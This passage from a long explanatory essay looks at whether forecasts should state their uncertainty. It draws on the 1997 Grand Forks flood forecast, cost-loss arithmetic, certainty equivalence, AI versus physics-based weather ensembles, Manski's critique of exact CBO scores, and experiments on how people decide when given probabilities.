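Just before a blizzard on 5 and 6 April, the forecasters' model pointed to a crest well below 49 feet, but they were reluctant to lower the figure. The blizzard then brought one to three inches of precipitation. According to the National Weather Service's day-by-day record, forecasters noted that precipitation was already above normal, dropped the words "with normal precipitation" and kept repeating 49 feet until 13 April. The agency's *Service Delivery* concludes that the repetition made 49 feet seem more certain than it was. Agency staff had generally cautioned users in words, without giving numbers for the uncertainty.

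#### Would a probability have changed what the city did?

The cost-loss rule favours more protection under every one of these estimates. A 10% chance of a $3.6 billion loss gives an expected loss of $360 million, so a measure that prevented a tenth of the damage would have been worth up to $36 million. By comparison, the Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood defence. An official in February would have had to guess the damage, but even a guess of $900 million, a quarter of the true figure, would have justified spending up to $9 million on the same measure.

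The arithmetic assumes, however, that some measure would have worked, and higher levees might not have. On 16 April the Corps alerted its construction staff to raise the levees to 54 feet, still short of the eventual crest. The levees that failed did so with the river between 51.6 and 53.0 feet, and several had severe seepage behind them. Because a levee can fail before the water reaches the top, the risk the city faced was larger than the chance of a crest above 52 feet. The seven weeks between the numerical outlook and the flood might have been long enough to build something higher and stronger, but nobody has shown that they were.

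Other measures could limit the damage even if the river could not be held back. Fargo gave up certain streets to save the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. From 14 to 18 April the Weather Service raised its forecast from 50 to 54 feet in steps of a foot or less, and each step encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the levees. By the time they saw that this would not be enough, it was too late to move people and materials to protect critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. If officials had known in March that 54 feet was a realistic possibility, they could have planned a second line of defence.

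Households could have bought insurance. In *National Weather Service to blame for error in flood crest?*, Benson (1997) reported for Minnesota Public Radio that the mayor of East Grand Forks, Lynn Stauss, said residents had trusted the 49-foot figure and were not to blame for having no flood insurance. Sales of flood insurance did jump after a Weather Service press conference in March at which an official predicted "more water than you've ever seen before". This shows that some people would act when they believed the danger was serious, but the warning gave no probability, so it does not show that "one chance in six" would have convinced them.

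Pielke's study of forecasts and responsibilities in the flood, *Who decides?* (1999), draws on interviews with decision-makers along the river in May 1997 (quoted at length in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*). Some had taken 47.5 to 49 feet as the full range of possible crests, others had taken 49 feet as the maximum or as exact, and others had allowed for errors of between 1 and 6 feet. The actual error was slightly less than 6 feet, so at least one of them had a realistic idea of the danger without help from the forecasters. Even a crude statement such as "an even chance of more than 49 feet, and perhaps one in six of more than 52" would have corrected those who took 49 feet as the maximum.

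Pielke concludes that people who misuse a prediction can end up worse off than they would have been without it. He also wants local communities to decide how much risk to bear, and the Weather Service to stay out of that decision. The cost-loss rule divides the work the same way, with the forecaster supplying the probability p and the city supplying the cost C and the loss L. In 1997 the city chose its 3-foot buffer without being told p, and the buffer was smaller than the typical past error.

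Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, blames both forecasters and officials for planning around the outcome they thought most likely and neglecting the worst case. He calls this "probability-thinking" and recommends thinking about possibilities instead. But the habit he describes is planning for a single outcome, which reasoning with probabilities does not require. A forecast distribution would have shown officials that higher flood crests were possible and roughly how likely they were.

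On balance, a stated probability would have given the city good reason to spend more on protection. It would probably have changed some cheap decisions, such as insurance and plans for a second line of defence, but it is doubtful that it would have saved the levees. The Weather Service has since begun to give probabilities. In February 2011 the Grand Forks City Council heard that the river had a 2–3% chance of reaching 60 feet, the most the city's permanent defences can hold. *Risk management and risk maximization* (2011) describes how the city engineer, Al Grasser, explained why such a small chance still deserved attention. A January outlook from the National Weather Service (2026) put the chance of minor flooding at Grand Forks above 65%.

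### When the average is enough

In the calendar and levee examples, errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, and an economist could object that these examples are hand-picked. In a large class of problems, the decision-maker can ignore the spread entirely, because the best decision is the one they would make if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon proved it in 1956 for planning over several periods, and Henri Theil generalised the result in 1957.

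The simplest case has one decision and a quadratic loss, meaning that the loss is the square of the error. If a firm orders q, and demand D has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[(q − D)²] = (q − μ)² + σ²

The firm controls only the first term on the right, and that term is smallest when q equals μ. With a mean of 1,000, the firm should order 1,000 whether the standard deviation is 20 or 200. A wider distribution increases the expected loss, but the firm can't reduce that loss by ordering a different amount.

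Simon and Theil showed that this still holds when each decision affects later ones, as long as linear equations link the periods. Suppose a factory must deliver D units in two months' time and learns D only after the first month. Producing x units in a month costs x², because overtime and wear make each extra unit dearer than the last. If the factory makes x now, it has to make D − x next month, and the expected total cost is

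x² + E[(D − x)²] = x² + (μ − x)² + σ²

This is smallest when x is half of μ. With an expected order of 1,000, the factory should make 500 now, and σ again has no effect. This is because the cost of making one unit fewer now and one more next month rises linearly with D, so its average over all possible values of D equals its value at the average D. With costs like these, a manager is right to demand a single number, since the decision depends only on the expected order.

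The result is a theorem, so its usefulness depends on how often its conditions hold. They fail for the factory if its capacity is limited. Suppose the order will be 800 or 1,200 units with equal probability, and the factory can make at most 600 a month. If the order were certain to be 1,000, the factory would make 500 each month and the limit would not matter. But if it makes 500 now and the order turns out to be 1,200, it will need to make 700 next month, which is over the limit. It has to make 600 now to be sure of filling the order. Power stations, hospital wards, warehouses and levees have similar limits. The river did Grand Forks little harm at 48 feet or at 51, but a few more feet cost billions. A quadratic curve centred on 49 feet does not come close to describing that jump in damage.

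The conditions also fail when people are unsure how well their own action will work, as William Brainard showed for economic policy in 1967. Suppose a firm wants to raise its sales by exactly 100 units. Each hour of advertising adds the same number of units throughout the campaign, but that number is uncertain, with an average of one and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the firm buys x hours, the expected squared miss is (100 − x)² + 0.25x². This is smallest at 80 hours, not 100, because each additional hour also makes the result more uncertain. Even with a quadratic loss and an exactly known average effect, the firm needs to know the standard deviation to choose the best number of hours.

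Even where certainty equivalence holds, the decision-maker needs the mean, which may be far from the most likely outcome. A spare part might have an 80% chance of selling no units next month and a 20% chance of selling ten. The most likely figure is zero and the mean is two. The decision-maker can act on the mean alone, but the forecaster has to consider the whole distribution to work it out. The spread also matters for other choices, such as how much to pay for information. If the factory knew the order in advance, it could make exactly half of it in each month, which would lower its expected cost by σ²/2, so it should pay at most that much to find out.

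Much everyday planning comes close to meeting the conditions. Almost any smooth cost curve is roughly quadratic near its lowest point, so the mean is nearly enough when errors are small compared with the distance over which costs change noticeably. In the calendar example, the penalty for ignoring the spread shrinks in proportion to the spread. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 200, ordering the mean would cost $8, compared with $3.50 for the best order, and the $4.50 saved would be too little to justify commissioning a forecast distribution.

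The shop with a standard deviation of 200 also needs only one number, 1,256, and a forecaster who works for this shop alone and knows its costs could report just that. Once the costs change, or another shop wants to use the forecast, 1,256 is no more useful than the mean. So the fourth premise needs a qualification. Decisions depend on the spread when costs are markedly lopsided, when a limit or threshold lies within the range of likely outcomes, or when the effect of the action is itself uncertain. In each case, the spread must also be large enough to matter. These conditions are common, particularly for the decisions with the largest consequences, but they do not apply to every decision.

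### Forecast skill and decision value

A forecaster with the better overall score may be the worse guide to a decision that depends on a particular part of the forecast distribution. Suppose the true chance of frost is 8%, and one forecaster states 4% and another 20%. The first is closer and has the better expected Brier score by 0.0128. But a grower who can protect a $1,000 crop for $50 should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If she follows the first forecaster, she leaves the crop exposed, at an expected loss of $80. If she follows the second, she protects it for $50. A grower whose protection costs $150 would do better with the first forecaster. Of the three probabilities, only the true 8% leads both growers to the right decision.

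*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) looked for this effect in real weather forecasts. It compared the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which come from a physics-based model, with those of an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen. For every day of 2021, each model supplied 50 possible courses of the weather up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated decision-makers across Europe. For each place and day, the simulated decision-makers chose the action with the lowest average loss over the 50 courses. Raeth and Ludwig then recorded the loss that action would have led to in the weather that actually occurred.

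One study compared an AI weather model with a physics-based one for protecting plants from frost. It covered lethal temperatures from −4°C to 4°C and varied the relative costs of protecting needlessly and failing to protect. The two models were about equally good at forecasting temperature 15 days ahead, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score. But growers' costs with the AI model were up to 15% lower for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones. A fruit grower and a cabbage farmer in the same district could therefore have good reason to choose different forecasts.

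The results for heat protection were similar. Ten days ahead, at high temperature thresholds, costs were up to 9% lower with the AI model, although its overall score for temperature was again about the same as the other model's. For wind power, the simulated operator had to promise one of ten levels of output or shut down, and paid a penalty for delivering less than promised. Costs for the wind operator differed little between the two models. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds, which an ordinary score also measures.

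Any decision problem with bounded costs yields a proper score, which is the cost a user incurs by choosing the best action according to the forecast. Conversely, every proper score corresponds to some decision problem. Someone who ranks forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score has therefore assumed a particular set of costs, usually without noticing. That score gives equal weight to every threshold, but a grower whose plants die at −4°C cares about the forecast near −4°C and not about whether the afternoon will reach 15 or 17°C.

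Raeth and Ludwig also measured the cost gap, which is the difference between the cost a user expects based on a forecast and the actual cost. The planner who underestimated the spread of calendar demand expected to lose $175 but lost $444 on average, a gap of about $269. In the frost problem, the AI model's average cost gap was up to 19% smaller than the physics-based model's for hardy plants and up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. A large gap matters even to a user who chooses the right action, because their budget will be wrong.

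These percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of costs and thresholds in a single year, so typical differences are smaller. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they invented plausible ones. Following earlier practice, they also checked each model against a different weather record, which could account for part of the reversal between hardy and sensitive plants. Their simulated users always chose the action with the lowest expected cost, but real users may not.

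Even so, the mismatch does not depend on the exact percentages, since the arithmetic of the two frost forecasters is enough to produce it. Users who know their own costs can test rival forecasts in the same way, by working out what acting on each would have cost them over past seasons. A public weather service cannot do this for everyone, because it does not know what a lost crop or an unnecessary night of heating costs each grower, but it can publish the distribution.

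## What managers and officials expect from forecasts

A weather service can publish a forecast distribution, but many people who pay for forecasts want one number. The executives Makridakis describes, for instance, objected that forecasting should reduce uncertainty and that a wide prediction interval was useless for planning production.

### Does an interval add uncertainty?

The interval seemed to add uncertainty because the executives compared it with a point forecast, which shows none. It is fairer to compare the interval with what the firm would know without the forecast. In the earlier example, a shop that knew only its average sales had a 95% prediction interval of ±39 units. Allowing for weekends and promotions narrowed it to ±24, a reduction of 15 units on each side. A manager who sees only the ±24 may think the forecaster has added uncertainty.

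In his section of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Makridakis recommends judging forecasts and their stated uncertainty against a simple benchmark, such as using today's share price to forecast tomorrow's. A forecaster could show managers the forecast's prediction interval next to the benchmark's. If both are well calibrated and equally wide, the managers have good reason to object, because the firm is paying for a forecast that adds nothing to what it already knew.

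### Taking one number from a distribution

Executives who need one number for the production schedule can take it from the forecast distribution once they have decided how much risk to accept. If they will tolerate a shortage in one month out of ten, they should schedule production at the 90% quantile of forecast sales. The finance department, which has to pay wages even in a poor month, may prefer the 10% quantile, which sales should exceed nine times out of ten.

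| Purpose of the number | Quantile | If the standard deviation is 20 | If the standard deviation is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production schedule | 90% | 526 | 577 |
| Central sales forecast | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Sales the firm can count on | 10% | 474 | 423 |

The wider distribution is useful here because it raises the production schedule by 51 units. The previous section showed how to calculate the right quantile from the costs of ordering too much and too little. Managers who cannot estimate the cost of a shortage can still say how often they would accept one.

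Most people already allow for uncertainty when they have a plane to catch. Makridakis points out that travellers leave for the airport much earlier than the average journey time requires, because missing a flight is worse than waiting for it. Someone driving to work on the same roads can leave less spare time.

A very wide interval can also be a reason to change the plan. In SAS's *A new favorite forecasting article (by Makridakis and Taleb)*, Michael Gilliland, who then marketed the company's forecasting software, advises firms against heroic efforts to reach unrealistic accuracy. If demand is too unpredictable to plan around, he suggests smoothing it or redesigning the supply chain to depend less on forecasts.

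The executives still have a point about how the forecaster presented the interval. They needed one production figure and got the two ends of a range. If the range was a 95% interval, scheduling production at the upper end would leave the firm short only one month in forty, which may be more caution than it wants. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* notes that adding a range to a point forecast triples the cognitive load, since the user has three numbers to consider instead of one. A forecaster who asks how often the firm can tolerate running short can supply the figure for the schedule and keep the full distribution for other uses.

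Officials who want a yes or no can get one. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, answers the complaint that decision-makers want to hear "safe" or "not safe" rather than a probability. It argues that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that once officials have defined that level, scientists can give a plain verdict. If the level were 99%, for example, scientists who put the probability that a food is harmless at 99.6% could call it safe.

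### Anxiety and the wish for control

Makridakis argues that people demand certainty because uncertainty makes them anxious. He and Taleb also blame an illusion of control, in which people pretend that accurate forecasting is possible. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based mainly on experience with clients and on examples such as the 2008 financial crisis.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski concludes that there is only weak evidence that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty. Some people cannot tolerate some kinds of uncertainty, but people differ widely. He has also pointed to a large body of survey research in which most people give sensible probabilities for events in their own futures, such as losing their job, and he sees no reason why policy makers should be less capable.

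Some experiments have found that people prefer single estimates to ranges and trust wide intervals less, while others have found the reverse, according to the review of earlier work in *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* (Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin, 2015). Anxiety may explain why some managers want a single number, but it cannot be the only reason.

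### Preferring a narrow estimate to a correct one

People may ask for narrow estimates because they are willing to give up some accuracy for more information. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. For one question, participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contained the answer.

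Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance between the true answer and the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range. This gives 14/10, or 1.4, for the narrow estimate and 16/250, or about 0.06, for the wide one. The wide estimate is more accurate by this measure, but the narrow one is more informative, and in their model people's preferences depend on the sum of the two.

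The participants' choice is easier to defend than it seems. The middle of the narrow range is slightly closer to the truth. The narrow range would also have had the better interval score, 190 against 250 (lower is better), if both ranges had been 90% prediction intervals. If they had been 95% intervals, the wide range would have scored better, with 250 against 370. Neither range came with a probability, so the result shows that people value narrow estimates but not that they value them too highly.

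People who produce estimates seem to make the same trade-off. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group answered as if chatting with a friend and chose how coarse an answer to give. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time, compared with 43% for the group asked for 95% intervals and 45% for the group asked for a best guess with a margin of error. The 95% intervals were not significantly wider than the other groups' ranges.

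The typical member of the group that gave 95% intervals would have had to make them 17 times as wide for 95% of them to contain the true value. At that width, a range of 200–260 million for the US population would have become one from below zero to 740 million. Students in class demonstrations called such ranges worthless. Yaniv and Foster suggest treating an intuitive range as a hint about the likely size of the error, because people's errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider.

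Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken question this reading in *Better Sure than Safe*. People give wider ranges for larger quantities and also make larger errors on them, so width and error would rise together even if people had no sense of which answers were doubtful. In estimates of the work needed for software projects, they found no clear relationship between width and error when both were measured relative to the size of the task. Users should therefore be wary of treating a colleague's casual range as a measure of risk.

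### Rewards for confident advisers

Yaniv and Foster also point out that advisers are rewarded sooner for being informative than for being accurate, because listeners can judge at once whether an estimate is informative but have to wait to find out whether it was accurate. By then they may have forgotten the forecast or blamed the error on something else.

Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether managers reward narrow intervals even when they can see the outcomes. They showed 37 software professionals, all with some experience of managing projects, two imaginary developers' estimates for the same five tasks. Both developers gave the same estimates of the most likely effort and claimed 90% confidence in their intervals. One developer's intervals were narrow and contained the actual effort on three tasks, while the other's were wide and contained it on four. Thirty-five of the 37 professionals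 said that, as a manager, they would prefer the estimates with the narrow intervals.

This preference is harder to defend than the one in the United Nations question. The average interval score is 23.7 hours for the narrow intervals and 15.8 for the wide ones, so the wide intervals were better even after the penalty for their width. Five tasks are too few to show which developer is better in general, but the participants had no other evidence. Most of them (29) thought the developer with narrow intervals knew more about how to do the tasks. Only 11 thought that developer knew more about the uncertainty, while 17 thought the other developer did.

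Jørgensen and colleagues then gave the two developers identical intervals and varied only the stated confidence. One developer claimed 90% confidence and the other claimed 60%, which was the actual share of outcomes inside the intervals. This time 15 participants preferred the more confident developer and 14 preferred the less confident one. Stating 60% confidence lost a developer much less support than giving a wide interval, so forecasters might meet less resistance if they fixed the range and stated its probability.

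Developers seem to know how managers will react. One told the researchers that a very wide interval "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence" and would be no use to the project manager. In related work, Jørgensen found that software professionals tended to see an overly exact point estimate that proved wrong, such as 975 hours instead of 1,000, as a sign of low competence, but they tended to see overly narrow intervals as a sign of high competence.

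Even an adviser with no wish to impress may ignore the confidence level requested. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students to estimate the effort for a programming task and give an interval with 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence, depending on their group. The median interval width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in the other three. If 0.8 was right for 50% confidence and errors followed a normal curve, the 99% intervals should have been about 3.1 times the estimate. A manager who asks an untrained colleague for a 99% interval may therefore get one only wide enough for 50% confidence.

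### Forecasts, targets and budgets

Some managers may want a single number because they are using the forecast as a target. Staff commit to reaching a target, so a range around it can look like permission to fall short. Under the narrower of the two sales distributions above, the sales staff have about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a target of 526 and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching 550. Managers who separate the target from the forecast can see how ambitious the target is. If they treat the target as a forecast, they may order materials for 550 units and have some left over.

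There is little evidence on how often firms confuse forecasts with targets. For their review, Petropoulos and colleagues asked a dozen practitioners and leading thinkers about the next decade of forecasting. Some of the more sceptical answers were that politics and gaming are to blame for the state of forecasting practice, and that senior managers neglect forecasts that contradict the message they want to convey. These are informed opinions, but they don't measure how common the confusion is.

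There may be a case for publishing less precise forecasts in government budgeting. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) analyses a model in which a government agency gives strategic advice about its own budget. In the model, a precise official growth forecast can make that advice less informative. Publishing broad categories instead, such as "strong" or "moderate" growth, can avoid this and lead to better budgets. The argument is weaker where a fiscal rule caps the agency's budget based on the official forecast.

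This result is theoretical, and it gives little support to those who want a single number, because broad categories work better than a precise point forecast in the model. It also applies only to what officials should publish. In the model, a treasury can keep its own detailed forecast while an independent fiscal council publishes the categories, without harming the treasury's budget decisions. A firm or a city that relied on the public forecast for its own plans would still lose the detail.

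### Incredible certitude in official forecasts

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Under what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Analysts can always get an exact answer from incomplete evidence by assuming enough. Manski calls such an answer a "conventional certitude" when people generally accept it as true. He uses "dueling certitudes" for the contradictory exact answers that rival analysts reach from different assumptions.

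Manski's main example of a conventional certitude comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces estimates, known as scores, of how bills before the US Congress would affect the federal budget. On 18 March 2010 its director, Douglas Elmendorf, sent the Speaker of the House a preliminary score for President Obama's health care legislation. The CBO and the staff of a congressional tax committee estimated that the legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. The 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about this figure (Manski, 2011, *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*).

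The New York Times reported the predicted $138 billion reduction without questioning it, along with a cost of $940 billion for the new insurance coverage. If the coverage had cost 15% more and nothing else had changed, the reduction would have disappeared. The cost depended on how millions of patients, employers and doctors would respond to new rules.

The CBO did acknowledge uncertainty about the decade after 2019, for which the same letter gave a "broad range", a reduction of between a quarter and a half of one percent of national income. A day later Elmendorf told another member of Congress that detailed projections so far ahead would not be meaningful, because insurance coverage and medical practice could change in ways that were hard to predict. Manski replies that such changes could begin soon after the law passed. Uncertainty may well grow with time, but it does not suddenly appear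 after ten years. Manski is confident that Elmendorf knew the ten-year figure was rough and gave an exact number because such figures have a formal role in the budget process.

Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. These could be the 10% and 90% quantiles of its forecast distribution, which would form an 80% prediction interval. If budget rules require a single figure, the CBO could choose one from the interval by a fixed convention, much as the production planners get their number.

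In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bill to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain and said it had aimed for the middle of the distribution of potential outcomes, but it gave no figures for the rest of that distribution.

Such intervals would be difficult to check. A score is the difference between the deficit with the law and the deficit without it, and nobody observes both. The CBO therefore could not count how many past outcomes fell inside its intervals, as a weather forecaster can. It would have to base much of the interval on how the score changes under different plausible assumptions, and choosing those takes judgement. An 80% interval for a bill would deserve less trust than an 80% interval for tomorrow's temperature, but reporting it would still be more honest than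 reporting $138 billion alone.

#### Why agencies give single numbers

Manski has collected several explanations for why analysts leave uncertainty out of their reports. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told him in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the agency expressed uncertainty in its official predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical offices feared losing funding if they raised too many doubts about their own figures. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound." President Lyndon Johnson is said to have rejected an economist's forecast with the words "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though Manski thinks the story may be apocryphal.

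These remarks show what advisers expect from their clients, but they are weak evidence about what clients could learn to use. Officials in other countries already work with ranges. The Bank of England publishes its growth forecasts as a fan chart, in which bands around the central forecast show how likely other outcomes are. According to a National Academies workshop report, Manski remarked that British estimates comparable to the CBO's include uncertainty.

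A better argument for a single number is that it makes a decision simpler, because officials can plan for one future instead of comparing many. Manski accepts this but warns that the decision may be worse if the number is not credible. A shared number may also help a group to coordinate. If both parties accept $138 billion, they can argue about the bill instead of the estimate. With a low and a high score, each party might quote whichever suited it. Manski's convention would settle which figure counts under the budget rules, but not which one politicians quote in speeches.

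Manski fears that people will stop trusting CBO scores altogether once they notice how fragile the numbers are. He warned of this in 2011, but in 2018 he still described the scores as broadly accepted. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats his general complaint that exact predictions are routine in economic policy analysis and expressions of uncertainty are rare. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) extends the criticism to American debate about climate change. Manski had earlier praised climate scientists for their efforts to quantify uncertainty, which suggests that public argument can be overconfident even when the research is careful.

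### What forecasters and users report

Forecasters often say that users ignore the uncertainty they are given. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts from universities, companies, governments and aid organisations about the harm forecasts can do. One said people tend to look only at the point forecast and discard the bounds. Another said a single number is "never good enough in decision-making systems", and a third warned that users who are told nothing about uncertainty make their own assumptions, which can be harmful.

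Rostami-Tabar and colleagues draw ten recommendations from the interviews, including communicating uncertainty, tailoring forecasts to the decision, and getting feedback from the people who use them. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise in forecasting, so the interviews are better evidence of forecasters' frustrations than of what users want.

In late 2013, Taylor and colleagues surveyed 50 people from European organisations in fields such as water management, energy and tourism that were interested in climate forecasts for the coming months and years. More respondents disagreed than agreed with the statement "We need to know what will happen not what might happen". Most said their organisation planned for rare but severe events.

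But most also wanted information in a form that made yes-or-no decisions easier, and most needed the provider to interpret some of it for them. On a scale from 1 to 5, recipients rated seasonal forecasts 4.3 for usefulness but only 2.8 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for ordinary weather forecasts. Most users of the longer-range forecasts did not receive information on how well past forecasts had matched the actual climate, and nearly half of those without it wanted it.

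The sample was small and skewed towards people likely to accept probabilities. Everyone in it was interested in climate forecasts, and at least 32 of the 50 had postgraduate degrees. A typical sales manager might be less tolerant of uncertainty and would probably need more help. The survey also asked people what they preferred, which doesn't show that they would understand it or make good decisions with it.

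Uncertainty can also get lost between the forecaster and the decision-maker. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a model that British policy makers used when debating a minimum price for alcohol. Many interviewees thought the debate had not adequately conveyed the model's uncertainty, although the people responsible for presenting its results knew the danger of sounding too certain. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figure was a model's estimate.

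Few figures exist on how often firms use prediction intervals. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 software projects in six organisations in the early 2000s and found that about 30% had used intervals when estimating the effort for individual activities. This is weak evidence about firms today, because it covers one industry two decades ago. Only three of the projects had records of actual effort detailed enough to compare with the intervals, so most of the project managers who asked for intervals could not find out whether the intervals were too narrow.

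## Whether people make better decisions when told the uncertainty

The fifth premise is that people can act on uncertainty once they know how large it is. Researchers test this by giving similar groups the same forecasts, telling only some groups the uncertainty, and comparing their decisions. Surveys of what managers and officials want cannot show whether a prediction interval would improve their decisions.

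### The road-salting experiment

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, published an experiment on this question in 2012. They adapted the task from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, and LeClerc (2014) describes the experiment in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Each of 304 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, the student saw a forecast low temperature, rated their trust in it and decided whether to salt the roads.

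Salting cost $1,000. Leaving the roads untreated cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing and $6,000 if it did not. By the cost-loss rule, students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. The budget was virtual, but the researchers paid students $1 in cash for every $1,000 they had at the end beyond what they would have had by salting every night.

All the students saw the forecast temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. A fourth received a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the one-in-six rule, but no explanation of the rule. On half of the nights, the forecast temperature was wrong by 3.3°F on average. On the other half, the researchers doubled the errors and adjusted the stated probabilities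 to match.

The researchers scored each decision by its expected cost, so that a lucky gamble did not count as a good choice. The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost per night than the best possible strategy. It covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| What the group saw | Extra cost, normal errors | Extra cost, doubled errors | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
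| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a probability in either form made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The benefit of the percentage grew from $49 a night to $166 when the forecast errors doubled. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice at both levels of error, students with probabilities salted more often once the errors doubled (72% of the time, up from 64%), while those without probabilities salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The latter apparently responded to worse forecasts by ignoring the danger, when they should have allowed for more of it. Trust fell in every group as the errors grew, and stating the probability did not significantly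 reduce the fall.

The students still decided so poorly that, on average, every group would have done better to ignore the forecasts and salt every night. Salting every night would have cost only $76 a night more than the best strategy when forecast errors were normal. When the errors doubled, it would have been the best strategy, because the chance of freezing was then never below 26%. The payment rule may partly explain the poor decisions, because a student who always salted was certain to win no cash, while one who risked not salting might win some and had no real money to lose.

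Few students seem to have worked out when salting was worthwhile. Of the 155 who saw probabilities, only two described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who reported a threshold for salting gave an average of about 27% or 31%, depending on the format, which was well above the correct 17%. On nights when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. This is worrying for floods and other disasters, where people may need to act on a chance that sounds small.

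The order of the forecasts also mattered. Among the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the four groups did not differ significantly, even after the forecasts improved. Students also trusted the accurate forecasts less when they came second (2.36) than when they came first (2.86). The experiment therefore supports the premise for people who start with good forecasts, but a probability may be of little help to people who have already received poor ones.

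#### Advice instead of a probability

In the experiment, telling students what to do did not lead to significantly better decisions than giving them the temperature alone, although the advice followed the best possible rule. LeClerc then explained the advice to new students, either by showing the arithmetic of costs and penalties or by describing its long-run benefits. Neither explanation raised trust or lowered the expected cost compared with unexplained advice, but students with advice made somewhat fewer errors when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold.

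In a third experiment, LeClerc combined advice with probabilities. Decisions cost $1,034 a night when the probability was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. No group saw the probability without the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice improved decisions. LeClerc suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, which an instruction does not let them do.

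### Forecasts that change from day to day

Forecasters sometimes hesitate to revise a forecast because they fear people will trust them less. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022) gives an example from October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters in Washington State warned of extreme winds that Saturday. The danger then receded, but they did not promptly downgrade the public forecast, and they faced national criticism when the winds did not arrive. The repeated 49-foot outlook at Grand Forks had a similar problem, except that the river rose higher than forecast.

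Burgeno tested this fear in four experiments. Students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall and advised schools whether to close. In the first three experiments, changing the forecast between Monday and Tuesday reduced trust, but in most cases an inaccurate Tuesday forecast reduced it more. Students who saw the forecast change also expected a wider range of outcomes and advised closing more often, so they learned something about the uncertainty from the change.

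Half of the 368 students in the first experiment also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow, but this had no significant effect. The stated probabilities in the main trials ranged from 30% to 60%, although heavy snow followed half the time at every level, so they gave students no information about the outcome. In the fourth experiment, Burgeno used forecasts of real storms and probabilities that matched the outcomes. These probabilities improved decisions and protected trust when forecasts proved inaccurate. Changes between the two forecasts also raised trust, perhaps because they alerted students to the uncertainty. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that users need calibrated probabilities.

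### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

Readers of a news report usually have no decision to make and never find out how accurate its figures were. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues studied such readers in four online experiments with 4,249 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told in a sentence that the estimate was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

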